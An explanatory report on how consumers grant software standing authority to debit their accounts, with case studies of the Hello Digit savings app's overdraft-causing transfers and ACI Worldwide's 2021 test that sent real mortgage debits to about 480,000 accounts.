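# Failure patterns in software granted standing authority to move consumers' money

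## How software gets permission to move a consumer's money

Standing authority is permission a person gives once for software to move their money without asking each time. Mortgage autopay depends on it, as do savings apps that take small sums from a checking account, robo-advisers (investment advisers whose software manages and trades clients' portfolios) and programs that trade cryptocurrency overnight. The practice is older than these apps. The Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network that carries batches of bank debits and credits, dates from the 1970s and now processes billions of transactions a year, according to *How ACH Works* by Nacha, the organisation that writes the network's rules. The newest software to receive this authority is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that can act for a user, such as by buying things or transferring money.

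Standing authority saves effort because nobody has to check each payment. For the same reason, an error can repeat for months, or reach thousands of accounts in a day, before anyone notices.

### Forms of standing authority

The most common form of permission is the preauthorized bank debit, in which a customer gives a company an account number and agrees that the company may collect from it. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, governs these debits in the US. Wolters Kluwer's *Preauthorized Transfers to a Consumer's Account (Direct Deposits)*, part of a compliance manual for banks, gives the legal definition of a preauthorized transfer as one that the consumer approved in advance, to occur at "substantially regular intervals" with no further action by the consumer. Nacha's *Meaningful Modernization* uses the similar phrase "standing authorization" for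 something different, an advance agreement under which the customer still has to start every payment, for instance by speaking to a voice assistant.

A card on file works much like a bank debit from the customer's side. The merchant stores the card number and charges it when something falls due. Under Cash App's *Autopay Terms* (2023), for example, a lender may collect loan payments from the borrower's balance in the app or from a linked debit card. The kind of card matters legally, because a debit card draws on a bank account and recurring charges to it need written consent under Regulation E, while credit cards come under a different statute. Customers mix the two up often enough that the official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, has a passage excusing merchants who asked and got the wrong answer. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection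 Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance.)

Discretionary power over an investment account lets an adviser choose and place trades without consulting the client. The money usually stays in the client's name, so a software error leaves the client with a portfolio that did worse than it should have, which is much harder to spot than a missing payment.

Cryptocurrency has its own two forms of permission, trading keys and token approvals. A trading key is a string of characters, issued by an exchange, that lets an outside program place orders in a customer's account. A token approval is an entry on a blockchain that lets a particular program withdraw a particular token from the user's wallet, up to a limit that can be effectively unlimited in size. Anyone who steals the key or exploits a flaw in the approved program can use the permission too, and a blockchain has no equivalent of a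 bank that refunds disputed debits.

A shared password is the least restricted of these permissions, since anyone who logs in as the customer can usually do whatever the customer can do. Only a contract limits how that access may be used. Oportun's *Terms and conditions* (2025) for a savings app make users responsible for keeping the usernames and passwords of their outside accounts up to date in the service. Users also grant the company a limited power of attorney "solely" to retrieve information. Transfers run through ACH under a separate permission.

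### One $50 debit through the ACH network

Suppose a gym collects $50 from a member's checking account on the first of every month, and the member agrees to this on the gym's website. eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, the government's online text of the rule, requires the agreement to be in writing, "signed or similarly authenticated", and requires the gym to give the member a copy. An electronic signature or a security code is enough, but the gym may not sign on the member's behalf after hearing a spoken yes. The gym keeps the record, and no later step requires it to send the record with the debit.

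As the first of the month approaches, the gym (the "originator", in the network's terms) sends the charge to a payment processor, or "third-party sender", which puts the $50 into a file with many other payments. Some companies skip this step and deal directly with their bank. ACI Worldwide, which later sent out real mortgage debits by mistake during a software test, is a third-party sender. It handles over 500 million bill payments a year, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023). Mortgage borrowers gave their consent and bank details to the mortgage company, which forwarded the details to ACI. A processor that receives details this way relies on the company's word that the customer agreed.

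The processor sends the file to its bank. NCUA's *Automated Clearing House*, a guide from the federal regulator of credit unions, describes this bank as the network's gatekeeper, responsible for the valid authorization of every debit it processes. The bank warrants to the rest of the network that the customer agreed to the debit, and it takes the debit back if the customer did not. It does not have to read the member's authorization form first. Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2014* (2014) advises such banks to vet companies when they take them on, monitor how many of their debits are returned, and review authorization forms when something else has raised concern.

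From there the file goes to one of two operators, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House, which sorts the entries and sends each to the right bank. The member's bank takes $50 out of the account. According to Nacha's *How ACH Payments Work*, every ACH debit settles on the same day or the next banking day.

According to the bulletin, the member's own bank "has no basis or information" for judging whether the member authorized a debit, because it has no relationship with the gym and the electronic message includes nothing about the underlying deal. The bank must accept the entry, and it learns of a questionable one only when the member contacts it.

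Only the gym and the member check consent. The gym wants the money, and the member may not read the bank statement. Everyone between them in the payment chain relies on a promise that the member consented.

If the member does object, the process works reasonably well. The member states that the debit was unauthorized, and the bank puts the $50 back and may return the debit to the gym's bank. The member's bank can also demand proof of consent, which the gym's bank has ten banking days to produce, or else agree to take the debit back. To stop a scheduled payment, the member must tell the bank at least three business days ahead. Once the bank knows the member has withdrawn consent altogether, it must block the gym's future debits without waiting for the gym to stop sending them.

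If the account holds only $30, the bank may pay anyway and overdraw the account, which can carry a fee, or it may return the debit unpaid. If the bank returns it, the gym may try again at most twice, within 180 days. This is one of the few limits in the system that a company cannot override in its own paperwork, so it applies even if the member signed a form allowing more attempts.

Nacha also looks for bad actors by tracking the overall rate at which a company's debits are returned as unauthorized. Since September 2015 the threshold has been 0.5 percent, or 50 returns a month for a gym that debits 10,000 members monthly. Only charges that customers dispute count towards it, so if a software error makes the gym charge 200 people who had cancelled, the gym exceeds the threshold only when more than 50 of them notice and dispute the charge.

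New rules in 2026 added monitoring but left this arrangement mostly unchanged. Nacha (2026) now requires companies, processors and their banks to have procedures for identifying fraudulent entries, and since June 19 that duty has applied regardless of their volume, as ePayResources' *Payments Industry News* (2026) reported. Customers' banks also have a monitoring duty for the first time, but it covers incoming credits, not debits like the gym's $50. The rules don't change the warranty by the company's bank or how federal law allocates liability, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*.

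### Amount, timing and purpose

A permission can leave open how much money moves, when it moves and what it is for. The gym membership fixes all three, so errors are easy to define. A debit of $500, or one on the ninth, is clearly wrong, and a simple program could catch it if the terms the member agreed to were sent with the payment.

Automatic payments for a gas bill can vary in amount. When a payment will differ from the last one or from the agreed sum, Regulation E requires that the customer get written notice of the amount and date at least ten days beforehand. The company may instead offer to give notice only when a bill falls outside a set range. The range must be one the customer could anticipate, and the CFPB's commentary suggests basing it on the highest winter bill and the lowest summer bill.

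Users of savings algorithms let the software choose both the amount and the timing of transfers. The savings app Digit, which the lender Oportun bought in 2021, analysed customers' checking accounts to determine "when and how much to save", in the CFPB's words. Under Oportun's current savings terms, transfers may happen several times a day, will probably vary in amount, and come without advance notice. They are capped at $2,000 a week, or $104,000 over a year. Users can pause saving or set a balance that the software should leave alone, but the terms make them responsible for keeping enough in the account to cover their expenses. Oportun collects automatic loan repayments over the same network, but under its *Automatic Payments Terms & Conditions* (2026), the amount and frequency are stated at enrollment.

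The older rules fit the savings algorithm awkwardly. A transfer whose date depends on the previous day's spending hardly recurs at "substantially regular intervals", and nobody can send ten days' notice of a payment that the program has not yet calculated. But the purpose of the transfers stays fixed, since the money goes into savings held for the user, who can withdraw it.

Permission given to an AI agent may leave all three open. Someone who tells an agent to keep the household stocked has not said what to buy, from whom, when or at what price. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a law firm's guide for developers, describes agents that make purchasing decisions and execute payments with little or no human involvement at the time. It treats whether the user legally authorized such a payment at all as a threshold question. The signed form usually settles that question for the gym,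 but an agent can make a purchase the user never wanted even when the paperwork is in order.

| Permission | Amount | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 gym membership | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Gas bill on autopay | Open, often within a range | Fixed | Fixed |
| Savings algorithm | Open, up to a cap | Open | Fixed |
| Robo-adviser | Open | Open | Limited to an agreed strategy |
| Token approval | Open, up to any limit the user chose | Open | Whatever the program's code allows |
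| AI agent | May be open | May be open | May be open |

These differences are a matter of degree. If a user gives an agent a spending cap and a list of approved shops, the permission becomes more like permission to pay the gas bill. But each detail left open is one that a bank, a payment processor or a simple program can't check, so the user has to do more of the checking that standing authority was supposed to spare them.

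### What a consent order can prove

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from consent orders. A consent order is a settlement in which a regulator states its findings and the company accepts obligations, usually without admitting the findings. ACI, for example, agreed to its order "without admitting or denying any of the findings of fact or conclusions of law", apart from those needed to establish the CFPB's jurisdiction.

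Judges have disagreed about whether that is good enough. In 2011 Judge Rakoff, a federal trial judge, refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the bank Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of investment firms, partly because it contained no facts "established either by admissions or by trials". An appeals court overturned the refusal in 2014, holding that the trial court had no right to demand that the SEC establish the truth of its allegations (*Harvard Law Review* comment on *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc*). *Of Truth, Pragmatism, and Sour Grapes* (Edwards, 2016) quotes the appeals court's summary that trials are "primarily about the truth" and consent decrees "primarily about pragmatism". Citigroup's settlement went before a judge, but the CFPB issued the ACI order in its own administrative proceeding.

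A consent order therefore proves that a regulator investigated, reached findings and obtained promises, but it does not prove the findings as a trial would. Its dates, sums and counts of accounts deserve more trust than its legal conclusions, because they are specific and the company had a chance to contest them before it signed. Companies tend to dispute the legal conclusions, such as "unfair" and "deceptive". After Apple settled with the CFPB in 2024 over its credit card, it contested the bureau's description more than the events. It strongly disagreed with the bureau's "characterization of Apple's conduct", Banking Dive reported, but in the same statement it referred to "inadvertent issues" that it had worked to fix.

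A company's silence is harder to interpret, because for more than 50 years the SEC settled only with parties who promised not to deny its allegations in public. It dropped that condition on May 18, 2026, in an announcement carried in Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026). A robo-adviser that settled before then may have never disputed the findings only because it had promised not to.

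The dollar figures need similar care because an order records what a company must pay, not what customers received. In 2024 the CFPB ordered Navy Federal Credit Union to refund more than $80 million in overdraft fees. In July 2025, under new leadership, it ended that order along with any refunds still outstanding. This account comes from *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (2026), a memo by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, advocacy groups that are fierce critics of that leadership. The groups count at least 23 settled actions in which the bureau ended or changed the order, including Apple's. Ending an order releases the company from its duties without finding that the original facts were wrong.

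### Choice of cases

The cases that follow meet three conditions. Real people's money was at stake, which excludes laboratory demonstrations. Software acted without approval for each transaction, which excludes the many scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send money. Each case also has a primary record, such as a regulator's order, a court filing or the company's own account of the incident.

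Cases selected this way show how standing authority fails but not how often, because enforcement records leave out the payments that went through correctly. ACI's erroneous test produced about 1.4 million entries, which is a huge number for one day but only about 0.3 percent of the payments the company handles in a year. That percentage is not a failure rate, because the order concerns a single incident. The records can also understate failures, since they leave out errors that nobody disputes, such as a $3 overcharge.

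The number of new cases also depends on the regulator. Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund report that by July 2026 the CFPB's new leadership had dismissed 23 pending enforcement actions and started one. The shortage of federal cases since early 2025 therefore doesn't show that the software has improved.

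## Hello Digit: a savings app that promised no overdrafts

Hello Digit, a San Francisco company founded in 2013, sold a savings app to people who had trouble saving on their own. For $5 a month, its software automatically moved small sums from a customer's checking account into savings. The company promised these transfers would never overdraw the account. In August 2022 the CFPB found that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts, that Digit had often refused to repay the resulting bank fees, and that it had kept interest despite promising not to.

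Digit had 600,000 paying members when its current owner bought it in December 2021 for about $211 million, according to Oportun.

### How the app chose its transfers

New customers gave Digit their online banking login, which a data provider used to read their balance and transactions. Every business day, Digit's algorithm used the balance, expected income, upcoming bills and recent spending to look for an amount the customer could spare. This description comes from Comparably's *Digit FAQs*, a copy of Digit's old help pages. Customers could not enter their bills by hand, so the software had to infer from past payments what they owed and when.

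Customers could pause saving for up to 30 days at a time, cap the daily amount for a savings goal, or set a "Safe Saving Level", a balance below which the app would stop saving. Digit recommended a level of at least $100 because it received updated balances at irregular times.

Digit held the savings in an account in its own name for its customers' benefit, so it could collect the interest. It told customers that it would keep none, but from as early as mid-2017 it kept "a significant amount", according to *Hello Digit, LLC*, the CFPB's summary of the case. Digit paid customers a savings bonus, which the help pages put at 1 percent a year. Even so, Digit decided how much customers saved and earned more when they saved more. Schwab's robo-adviser raised a similar conflict of interest. The CFPB found that the false statement about interest was a violation, but it did not accuse Digit of adjusting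 the algorithm to earn more.

### How a safe-looking transfer overdraws an account

Digit often worked from an old balance. Depending on the bank, its data provider refreshed the balance twice a day or only every two to three days. Each withdrawal then reached the checking account a business day after Digit created it, and the customer could not cancel it in between. During both delays, the customer could spend money and bills could arrive.

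The amounts in the example below are invented, but the delays match those in the help pages. A customer has $220 on Monday morning and a Safe Saving Level of $100. A quarterly car insurance payment is due on Wednesday, and the software has not recognised it as a regular bill.

| Day | Event | Actual balance | Latest balance Digit has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Data provider reads the account | $220 | $220 |
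| Monday evening | Customer buys $50 of groceries | $170 | $220 |
| Tuesday | Digit schedules a $20 transfer | $170 | $220 |
| Wednesday | Insurer collects $160 | $10 | $220 |
| Wednesday | The $20 transfer posts | −$10 | $220 |
| Wednesday | Bank charges a $35 overdraft fee | −$45 | $220 |

On Tuesday the $20 transfer looked harmless because, by Digit's figures, it left $200 in the account, twice the customer's chosen minimum. Without it, the customer would have ended Wednesday with $10 and no fee. The customer still owned the $20 but couldn't withdraw it until the transfer cleared. Pausing the app on Tuesday evening would not have helped, since a pause stopped only new transfers.

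The order in which the bank posts the payments also matters. If Digit's $20 transfer goes out before the insurance payment, the balance falls from $170 to $150 and then to −$10. The fee is the same, but on the bank statement the insurance payment now appears to have caused it. A company that promises to repay only the fees it caused can dispute a case like this.

### Why the guarantee could not hold

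Digit's "no overdraft guarantee" combined a prediction that the app "never transfers more than you can afford" with an offer to repay the bank's fee in the unlikely event that the prediction was wrong.

A forecast can't guarantee that a transfer will never cause an overdraft, because whether the customer can afford Tuesday's transfer depends partly on what happens on Wednesday. To rule out overdrafts, the app would have to leave enough in the account to cover anything the customer could spend before the transfer posted. For someone with $220, that means saving nothing. With any smaller margin, some customers will be overdrawn. Fresher data would have reduced the risk, since Digit would have known about the groceries, but it couldn't have shown a car repair that hadn't happened yet.

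When the CFPB announced the order, Oportun said it disagreed with the bureau but was "happy to have it settled", Banking Dive reported. The company also said that Digit transfers caused overdraft fees less than 0.008 percent of the time, or fewer than one transfer in 12,500. The CFPB gave a share of users instead of transfers, alleging that 1 to 2 percent of users had incurred overdrafts because of the service, according to *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (Goodman and Tilley, 2022), a law firm's summary of the order.

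Both figures could be right, because Oportun counted transfers and the CFPB counted people. If each transfer has a 0.008 percent chance of causing a fee, the chance of at least one fee in n transfers is 1 − 0.99992ⁿ. That is about 1 percent for 125 transfers and about 2 percent for 250, or roughly one transfer every banking day for a year. The calculation assumes equal risk for every customer, but in practice the risk would fall mostly on those with low balances, who could least afford a fee. In 2021, 1 to 2 percent of Digit's members was 6,000 to 12,000 people.

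It is debatable whether this makes the algorithm "faulty", as the CFPB called it. The violations it found were all deceptive statements. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, suggested that the bureau repeatedly mentioned the algorithm to cast algorithms in a bad light. An error rate below one in 12,500 could be respectable for a savings tool. Digit also claimed that a feature for moving money back into low checking accounts saved customers an average of two overdraft fees a year. If so, the app may have prevented more fees than it caused, though Digit had told customers to expect none.

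Digit could have kept its promise to repay overdraft fees, because the company decided whether to pay. At Oportun's error rate and $35 a fee, repaying every fee would have cost about 0.28 cents per transfer. For a customer with 250 transfers a year, that is 70 cents, compared with $60 in subscription charges. Digit would have needed a way to screen out fees it hadn't caused, but genuine claims would have cost so little that it had little reason to refuse them.

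In an honest guarantee, Digit would have told customers that its app estimates what they can spare, sometimes from a balance several days old, and that it had overdrawn one or two users in a hundred. Digit would also have promised to repay the fee whenever a transfer contributed to the shortfall, even if another payment posted last. Albert, which runs a rival app, comes closer to this in its *External overdraft reimbursement policy*, acknowledging that timing can cause overdrafts in rare cases. Customers must still notice the fee themselves, file a claim within 90 days, and send a screenshot showing the Albert transaction that caused it.

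### Five years of complaints

Customers were the first to notice the overdrafts. According to the CFPB, Digit received complaints about them every day and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement from 2017 onwards, an average of more than 30 requests a day.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of the order, the CFPB found that Digit knew from the app's inception that its algorithm could not precisely predict a suitable amount to transfer, and that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts. Goodman and Tilley write that the bureau also said Digit knew the algorithm sometimes used outdated or inaccurate information.

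Digit received thousands of complaints about overdrafts. Any one of them might have come from a misunderstanding or a fee that another payment had caused, but together they gave Digit a better measure of its error rate than anyone outside the company could have had. Digit could have responded by dropping its no-overdraft guarantee, leaving more money in customers' accounts or repaying fees without arguing.

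Digit was still advertising its no-overdraft guarantee in March 2020, when Consumer Reports (2020) wrote to the CFPB about four savings apps. Consumer Reports contrasted the guarantee on Digit's website with its terms of service, which made customers responsible for bank fees, including fees for insufficient funds. The terms also made customers solely responsible for judging whether the amounts Digit took were acceptable. Consumer Reports thought this was a lot to ask of people who had bought the service to avoid thinking about saving. It had also found overdraft complaints on social media and noted that none of the four companies offered a support phone number.

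Two of the other apps, Trim and Truebill, let users choose the amount and timing of their savings transfers. Digit and Albert let an algorithm choose both by default, and the overdraft complaints Consumer Reports found were about these two apps. A handful of posts can't establish which design is safer, but customers who choose the date and amount know when to expect the debit.

GOBankingRates' *Digit Review* gave another version of Digit's promise, telling readers that the company would repay up to two overdraft fees. Depending on the source, customers could expect Digit to repay every fee, two fees or none, and those who had read the terms of service had good reason not to request repayment.

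The CFPB opened its inquiry with a formal demand for information in 2020, the same year as the letter. It issued its order in August 2022, about five years after the start of the period for which it counted reimbursement requests. Nacha's monitoring was unlikely to catch the problem sooner, because it looks for unauthorized debits and Digit's customers had authorized theirs.

### A $2.7 million penalty and $68,145 in redress

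The CFPB fined Digit $2.7 million and ordered it to pay customers at least $68,145. The penalty was about 40 times the redress and went to the bureau's victims relief fund. It was modest for a business of Digit's size, equal to roughly four to seven weeks of subscriptions. Customers who joined before July 2019 paid $2.99 a month and later ones paid $5, so 600,000 members would have brought in between $1.8 million and $3 million a month.

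The redress covered only customers who had asked Digit to repay an overdraft fee caused by its transfers and been refused. Oportun said that Digit owed 1,947 customers about $35 each. The $68,145 total comes to exactly $35 per customer, a typical overdraft fee, so it seems to allow one fee per person.

That is less than 3 percent of the nearly 70,000 requests, which is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's statement that Digit "often denied" customers who asked for their money back. Digit may have denied many other requests because its transfers had not caused the fee, and the redress excludes those. It may also have paid some customers after first refusing them, or refused the same customer several times. In its case summary, the bureau wrote more mildly that Digit "did not always reimburse" customers. For fees the app caused, the redress figure fits this wording better.

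The number of requests isn't a reliable count of the fees Digit caused, either. At Oportun's error rate, Digit would have had to make at least 875 million transfers to cause 70,000 fees. Even if it had made one transfer every banking day for each of 600,000 members from the start of 2017 until the order, the total would have been only about 840 million. So either many requests were for fees that other payments had caused, or the app's error rate was at some point higher than Oportun's figure.

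The total harm is unknown. If all 70,000 requests had been for genuine $35 fees, they would have come to $2.45 million. The total could be higher, because this figure leaves out people who paid a fee and never asked for it back, as well as knock-on costs such as a late charge on a bill the bank declined to pay. The interest Digit kept is a separate loss, and the CFPB described the redress only as repayment for overdraft fees.

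### The order and the app since 2022

Digit neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order lasts five years, according to Goodman and Tilley, which takes it to August 2027. It appeared to be still in force in August 2026, when the CFPB's docket for *Hello Digit, LLC* listed only the order and the company's agreement to it, both from August 10, 2022. In September 2025, the CFPB posted a notice when it ended the lender Enova's order early, but it had posted none for Digit. It is less clear how closely the bureau still checks compliance, given its reduced enforcement since 2025.

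The order prohibits Digit from misrepresenting its automatic savings tool, and it required the company to submit a compliance plan for the bureau's approval. It doesn't make each overdraft a violation, so one way to comply was to promise less, as Oportun was doing by December 2022. Oportun's *Terms of Use* (2022), which covered a combined banking and savings service, described the company's algorithm as "a computer program, not a psychic" and said the company "may have" a policy of repaying some of the overdraft fees it caused.

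That service had one feature that would have helped the customer with the insurance bill. The day before an automatic transfer from a customer's outside bank, Oportun told the customer how much it would take, so a customer expecting a bill that the software hadn't accounted for could skip the transfer.

The savings app continues as Set & Save, still at $5 a month. Oportun discloses in the current terms that it may earn interest on members' savings and that members will receive none. Members have saved more than $12.8 billion with the app since 2015, according to Oportun (2026). In July 2026, the company added Smart Bills, an AI feature that identifies recurring expenses members may want to add and sets money aside before they fall due. This addresses one of the old app's weaknesses, which was that customers could not tell it about their bills.

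Oportun still advertises the amounts it moves as "safe-to-save". It warns in its terms that a transfer may take up to five business days to post, and that other transactions in the meantime can overdraw the member's bank account.

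## ACI Worldwide: a software test that debited real mortgage payments

On Friday, April 23, 2021, contractors for the payment processor ACI Worldwide tested its software with the real bank details of people who paid their mortgages through Mr. Cooper, a mortgage servicer (a company that collects loan payments, often on behalf of another lender). The test files went to the borrowers' banks as genuine payment instructions, and debits hit about 480,000 homeowners' accounts overnight. Unlike Digit's customers, who had agreed to the transfers that overdrew their accounts, these homeowners had not agreed to the debits.

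ACI cancelled out nearly all the debits before any money moved, but many borrowers could not use their own money that weekend, and some paid fees. The fullest accounts are the CFPB's June 2023 consent order and ACI's October 2023 agreement with state attorneys general (Colorado Attorney General, *Assurance of Discontinuance/Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, 2023).

### A speed test with real accounts

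Mr. Cooper's borrowers paid through Speedpay, a platform ACI bought from Western Union in May 2019. Western Union continued to support it through February 2021. When ACI took over support on March 1, the platform still ran in Western Union's computer environment, and vendors from before the sale still provided some services.

Less than eight weeks later, on Friday, April 23, contractors ran a performance test. ACI wanted Speedpay to generate payment files for Mr. Cooper faster, and the test simulated that work using account numbers and amounts from payments ACI had processed earlier. The test sent out 1,432,821 entries, totaling $2,389,173,559.05, to 478,568 accounts. All but 1,444 of the entries were debits. Each account received an average of about three entries of about $1,667 each, or just under $5,000 in total.

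Some borrowers fared much worse than the average. A woman on Long Island found five mortgage debits totalling more than $10,000, according to RiverheadLocal's *Local homeowners shocked by thousands in unauthorized mortgage payments withdrawn* (2021). She said she had never set up automatic payments and didn't pay her mortgage online. Other borrowers complained on social media that they weren't on autopay either.

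ACI's stored data probably explains this. According to the CFPB, Mr. Cooper passed borrowers' bank details to ACI whether they authorized a single payment or a recurring one. A processor needs only those details to send a debit, so the test could debit someone who had paid electronically once as easily as someone who had given standing authority.

### Five barriers

ACI's policy required testers to use dummy data or real data with the identifying details removed, but the contractors got around it. State regulators found that ACI's training and supervision had not ensured that vendors sent requests for live databases to the right group. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, ACI must now prevent anyone from bypassing its request-ticket system by email, phone or message, which suggests that the contractors may have obtained the data that way.

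Real data can be safe for testing if someone first replaces the names and account numbers with invented ones, a step called scrubbing. According to the CFPB, no ACI employee or contractor checked that the data had been scrubbed.

The next barrier should have been the separation of test and live systems. A properly separated test system has no route to the bank, so it can't send a file there even if the file contains real account numbers. Speedpay's systems lacked that separation. Soon after the incident, ACI reviewed its server settings and blocked communication between the test and live servers. Mr. Cooper later alleged that the tests had run in a "live production environment", according to HousingWire's *Mr. Cooper sues ACI for damages related to unauthorized mortgage payments*.

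Separation would have protected borrowers even though the contractors broke the data policy. Good dummy data alone would also have protected them, because a debit to an invented account takes no one's money.

Speedpay could then have caught the files before sending them, but it treated them as authentic. Most people pay their mortgage once a month, and these files charged many borrowers several times on the same day. Counting debits per borrower could have held back much of the batch, and comparing each debit with the borrower's scheduled payments could have caught nearly all of it.

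ACI's bank was the last check before the ACH network, and it submitted the files without knowing they were unusual. The number of entries might not have looked strange by itself, since ACI handles about 1.4 million bill payments on an average day, but it was very large for one mortgage servicer. Mr. Cooper serviced a little over four million loans, so the test generated about a third as many entries as a month of ordinary payments on all of them. A daily limit for each of ACI's clients might have stopped the entries.

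The five barriers were less independent than they look. The data policy and the scrubbing relied on the same contractors following ACI's rules. Speedpay and the bank both treated a correctly formatted file as a real one. Once the test files reached the live system, no later check was designed to verify that they belonged there.

### From Saturday's complaints to Monday's settlement

Borrowers discovered the error before ACI did. RiverheadLocal reported that they woke on Saturday to overdraft notices, and those who called Mr. Cooper couldn't get through. The complaining borrowers it described had accounts at Chase, whose staff could not explain the debits. Mr. Cooper told ACI that morning that complaints were growing. At about 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, Mr. Cooper acknowledged on social media that some customers were "experiencing payment issues", wording that made many of them angrier. By evening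 it had blamed its payments vendor and promised a fix by the end of Monday.

ACI corrected the error by reversing the entries. An ACH reversal leaves the original payment in place and adds a new entry for the same amount in the opposite direction, so a $1,667 debit needs a $1,667 credit. ACI sent the reversing files to its bank on Saturday, and they entered the network on Sunday. The original entries and the reversals both settled on Monday, April 26.

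ACI told the attorneys general that it had offset about 99.998 percent of the erroneous debits before any funds left consumers' accounts. If so, only about 29 of the 1.4 million debits took money from an account. The CFPB wrote only that ACI had offset the entries in time for "the majority of consumers' accounts".

ACI reversed the debits quickly, partly because it had the original files and so knew exactly which entries to cancel. It was also lucky that the test ran on a Friday, which left the whole weekend to respond before the debits settled. If the contractors had run the test on a Monday, the debits could have settled on Tuesday, the day the complaints would have arrived.

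The correction returned too much money to about 1,200 borrowers, a total of $2.86 million, or roughly $2,400 each, according to *Nationstar Mortgage $10,550,000 ACH Settlement* (Gendron, 2023). (Nationstar is Mr. Cooper's former name.) Such overpayments can happen when a borrower's bank rejects a debit and the reversing credit arrives anyway. ACI gave up its right to recover the money.

Some accounts also took much longer to fix. Mr. Cooper (2021) said on the Tuesday that it knew of no customer still waiting for an incorrect debit to be reversed. ACI later told the attorneys general that it had corrected all the affected accounts by the end of May, more than a month after the test.

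### Harm from temporarily missing money

A bank can set aside money for a pending debit before it settles. This reduces the customer's available balance, which is the amount they can spend now, so a customer can run out of spendable money before any has left the bank.

Suppose a borrower had $4,000 in checking and received $5,000 in erroneous debits. If the bank counted them immediately, the available balance on Saturday was −$1,000. The bank might then decline the borrower's card at the supermarket, or cover the purchase and charge an overdraft fee. On Monday the debits and the reversing credits settled together. That restored the $4,000, but it did not refund the fee, and it came too late for a borrower who needed groceries on Saturday.

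The CFPB reported that one bank, which it did not name, had recorded more than $330 million in erroneous debits to over 60,000 accounts by Saturday morning, an average of about $5,500 per account. Some 7,300 of the affected customers, or about one in eight, had lost more than $10,000 from their available balances overnight. In Texas, the errors affected close to 40,000 accounts and caused "interim financial hardships for many consumers", according to the Texas Department of Banking (2023).

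Although the weekend helped ACI, it made things worse for these borrowers. When the Long Island woman went to her branch on Saturday, staff told her they could do nothing until Monday because the debits were still pending. Some other banks froze customers' accounts, HousingWire reported, citing Mr. Cooper's lawsuit.

It is unclear how many people lost money. On April 27, four days after the test, Mr. Cooper said it knew of about 100 customers who might have paid fees for insufficient funds. That figure still appeared more than two years later in National Mortgage News' *CFPB fines ACI Worldwide $25 million for mortgage servicing error*. But by October 2023, about 2,710 people had told Mr. Cooper of financial harm, according to the Colorado Attorney General, and the full indirect effect was still undetermined.

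The count of 2,710 may include losses other than fees, so it isn't directly comparable with the count of 100. But 100 was much too low as a count of the people left worse off. The larger figure is only about 0.6 percent of the affected accounts, and it leaves out anyone who absorbed a fee without complaining or spent Saturday on the phone to a bank.

### The CFPB's findings and order

The CFPB found that ACI had violated Regulation E by debiting accounts without valid written authorization. An old mortgage authorization was not enough, because it did not cover these amounts on these dates. The finding applied only to entries that "resulted in fund transfers", which may have been a small share of the total. The bureau's press release was less precise, describing about 1.4 million withdrawals without valid authorization.

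The bureau also found that ACI had acted unfairly, which it could do without showing that a transfer had gone through. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Borrowers lost the use of their money and faced fees. They could not have predicted the debits, and the errors benefited nobody. The bureau treated ACI's weak data security as a separate unfair practice.

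ACI agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, about $52 for each affected account and nearly 18 percent of its 2022 net income. It did not admit wrongdoing. The order included no payments to borrowers. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director at the time, said their accounts had "now been fixed".

The order prohibits ACI from using consumers' financial information in tests and requires synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. ACI can make an exception for a compelling business reason, but it needs a written justification, approval from a designated security official, and consent from every consumer whose data it would use. Repeating the 2021 test with real data would require consent from nearly half a million people. ACI's agreement with the attorneys general, however, allows exceptions without consumers' consent.

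ACI must also be able to detect duplicate or erroneous entries before they enter the network. The attorneys general added a daily comparison between the files ACI sends to its bank and the bank's records. That could catch a batch the bank had processed twice, but it would not have caught the 2021 error by itself, because the two would have matched.

ACI had to hire an independent consultant to review its data security. Its board then had to draw up a plan to correct any weaknesses the consultant found and to name the directors responsible for compliance. The board, the president and the head of information security must review ACI's annual compliance report and swear to it under penalty of perjury. The order runs until at least June 2028, and the CFPB's case page, *ACI Worldwide Corp. and ACI Payments Inc* (2023), lists no early termination.

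In its reply, ACI Worldwide (2023) stressed that Speedpay was a recent addition and that the error came shortly after it took over the platform's "legacy data environment". Its internal review found that people had not followed its policies. It said it had acted swiftly to prevent any consumer loss and that consumers' money and personal information had "remained safe".

The handover helps explain the error. ACI had inherited the platform's environment and some of its vendors, and had been in charge for less than two months. But it had owned Speedpay for almost two years, which gave it time to plan the transition, and it chose to run a high-volume test before separating the systems. The claim that money remained safe is fair if it means that very little left borrowers' accounts permanently, but it doesn't address the harm to anyone whose card didn't work on Saturday.

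### Who repaid borrowers

Mr. Cooper promised that customers would not be responsible for any fees, and within days it was reimbursing the fees it knew about. ACI said it was working with Mr. Cooper on "all necessary fee refunds", according to National Mortgage News. According to the later class settlement, Mr. Cooper paid borrowers about $190,000 in damages. In its agreement with the attorneys general, ACI certified that all known financial harm had been compensated or otherwise put right, and promised to cover any further verifiable harm.

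Borrowers also brought class actions. In the settlement, ACI set aside $5 million for payments of about $100 per person, $1 million for proven losses that nobody had reimbursed, and up to $500,000 more depending on how many people filed claims. A federal court in North Carolina gave final approval on June 6, 2023, according to Top Class Actions' *Dugan, et al. v. Nationstar Mortgage LLC, et al* (2023).

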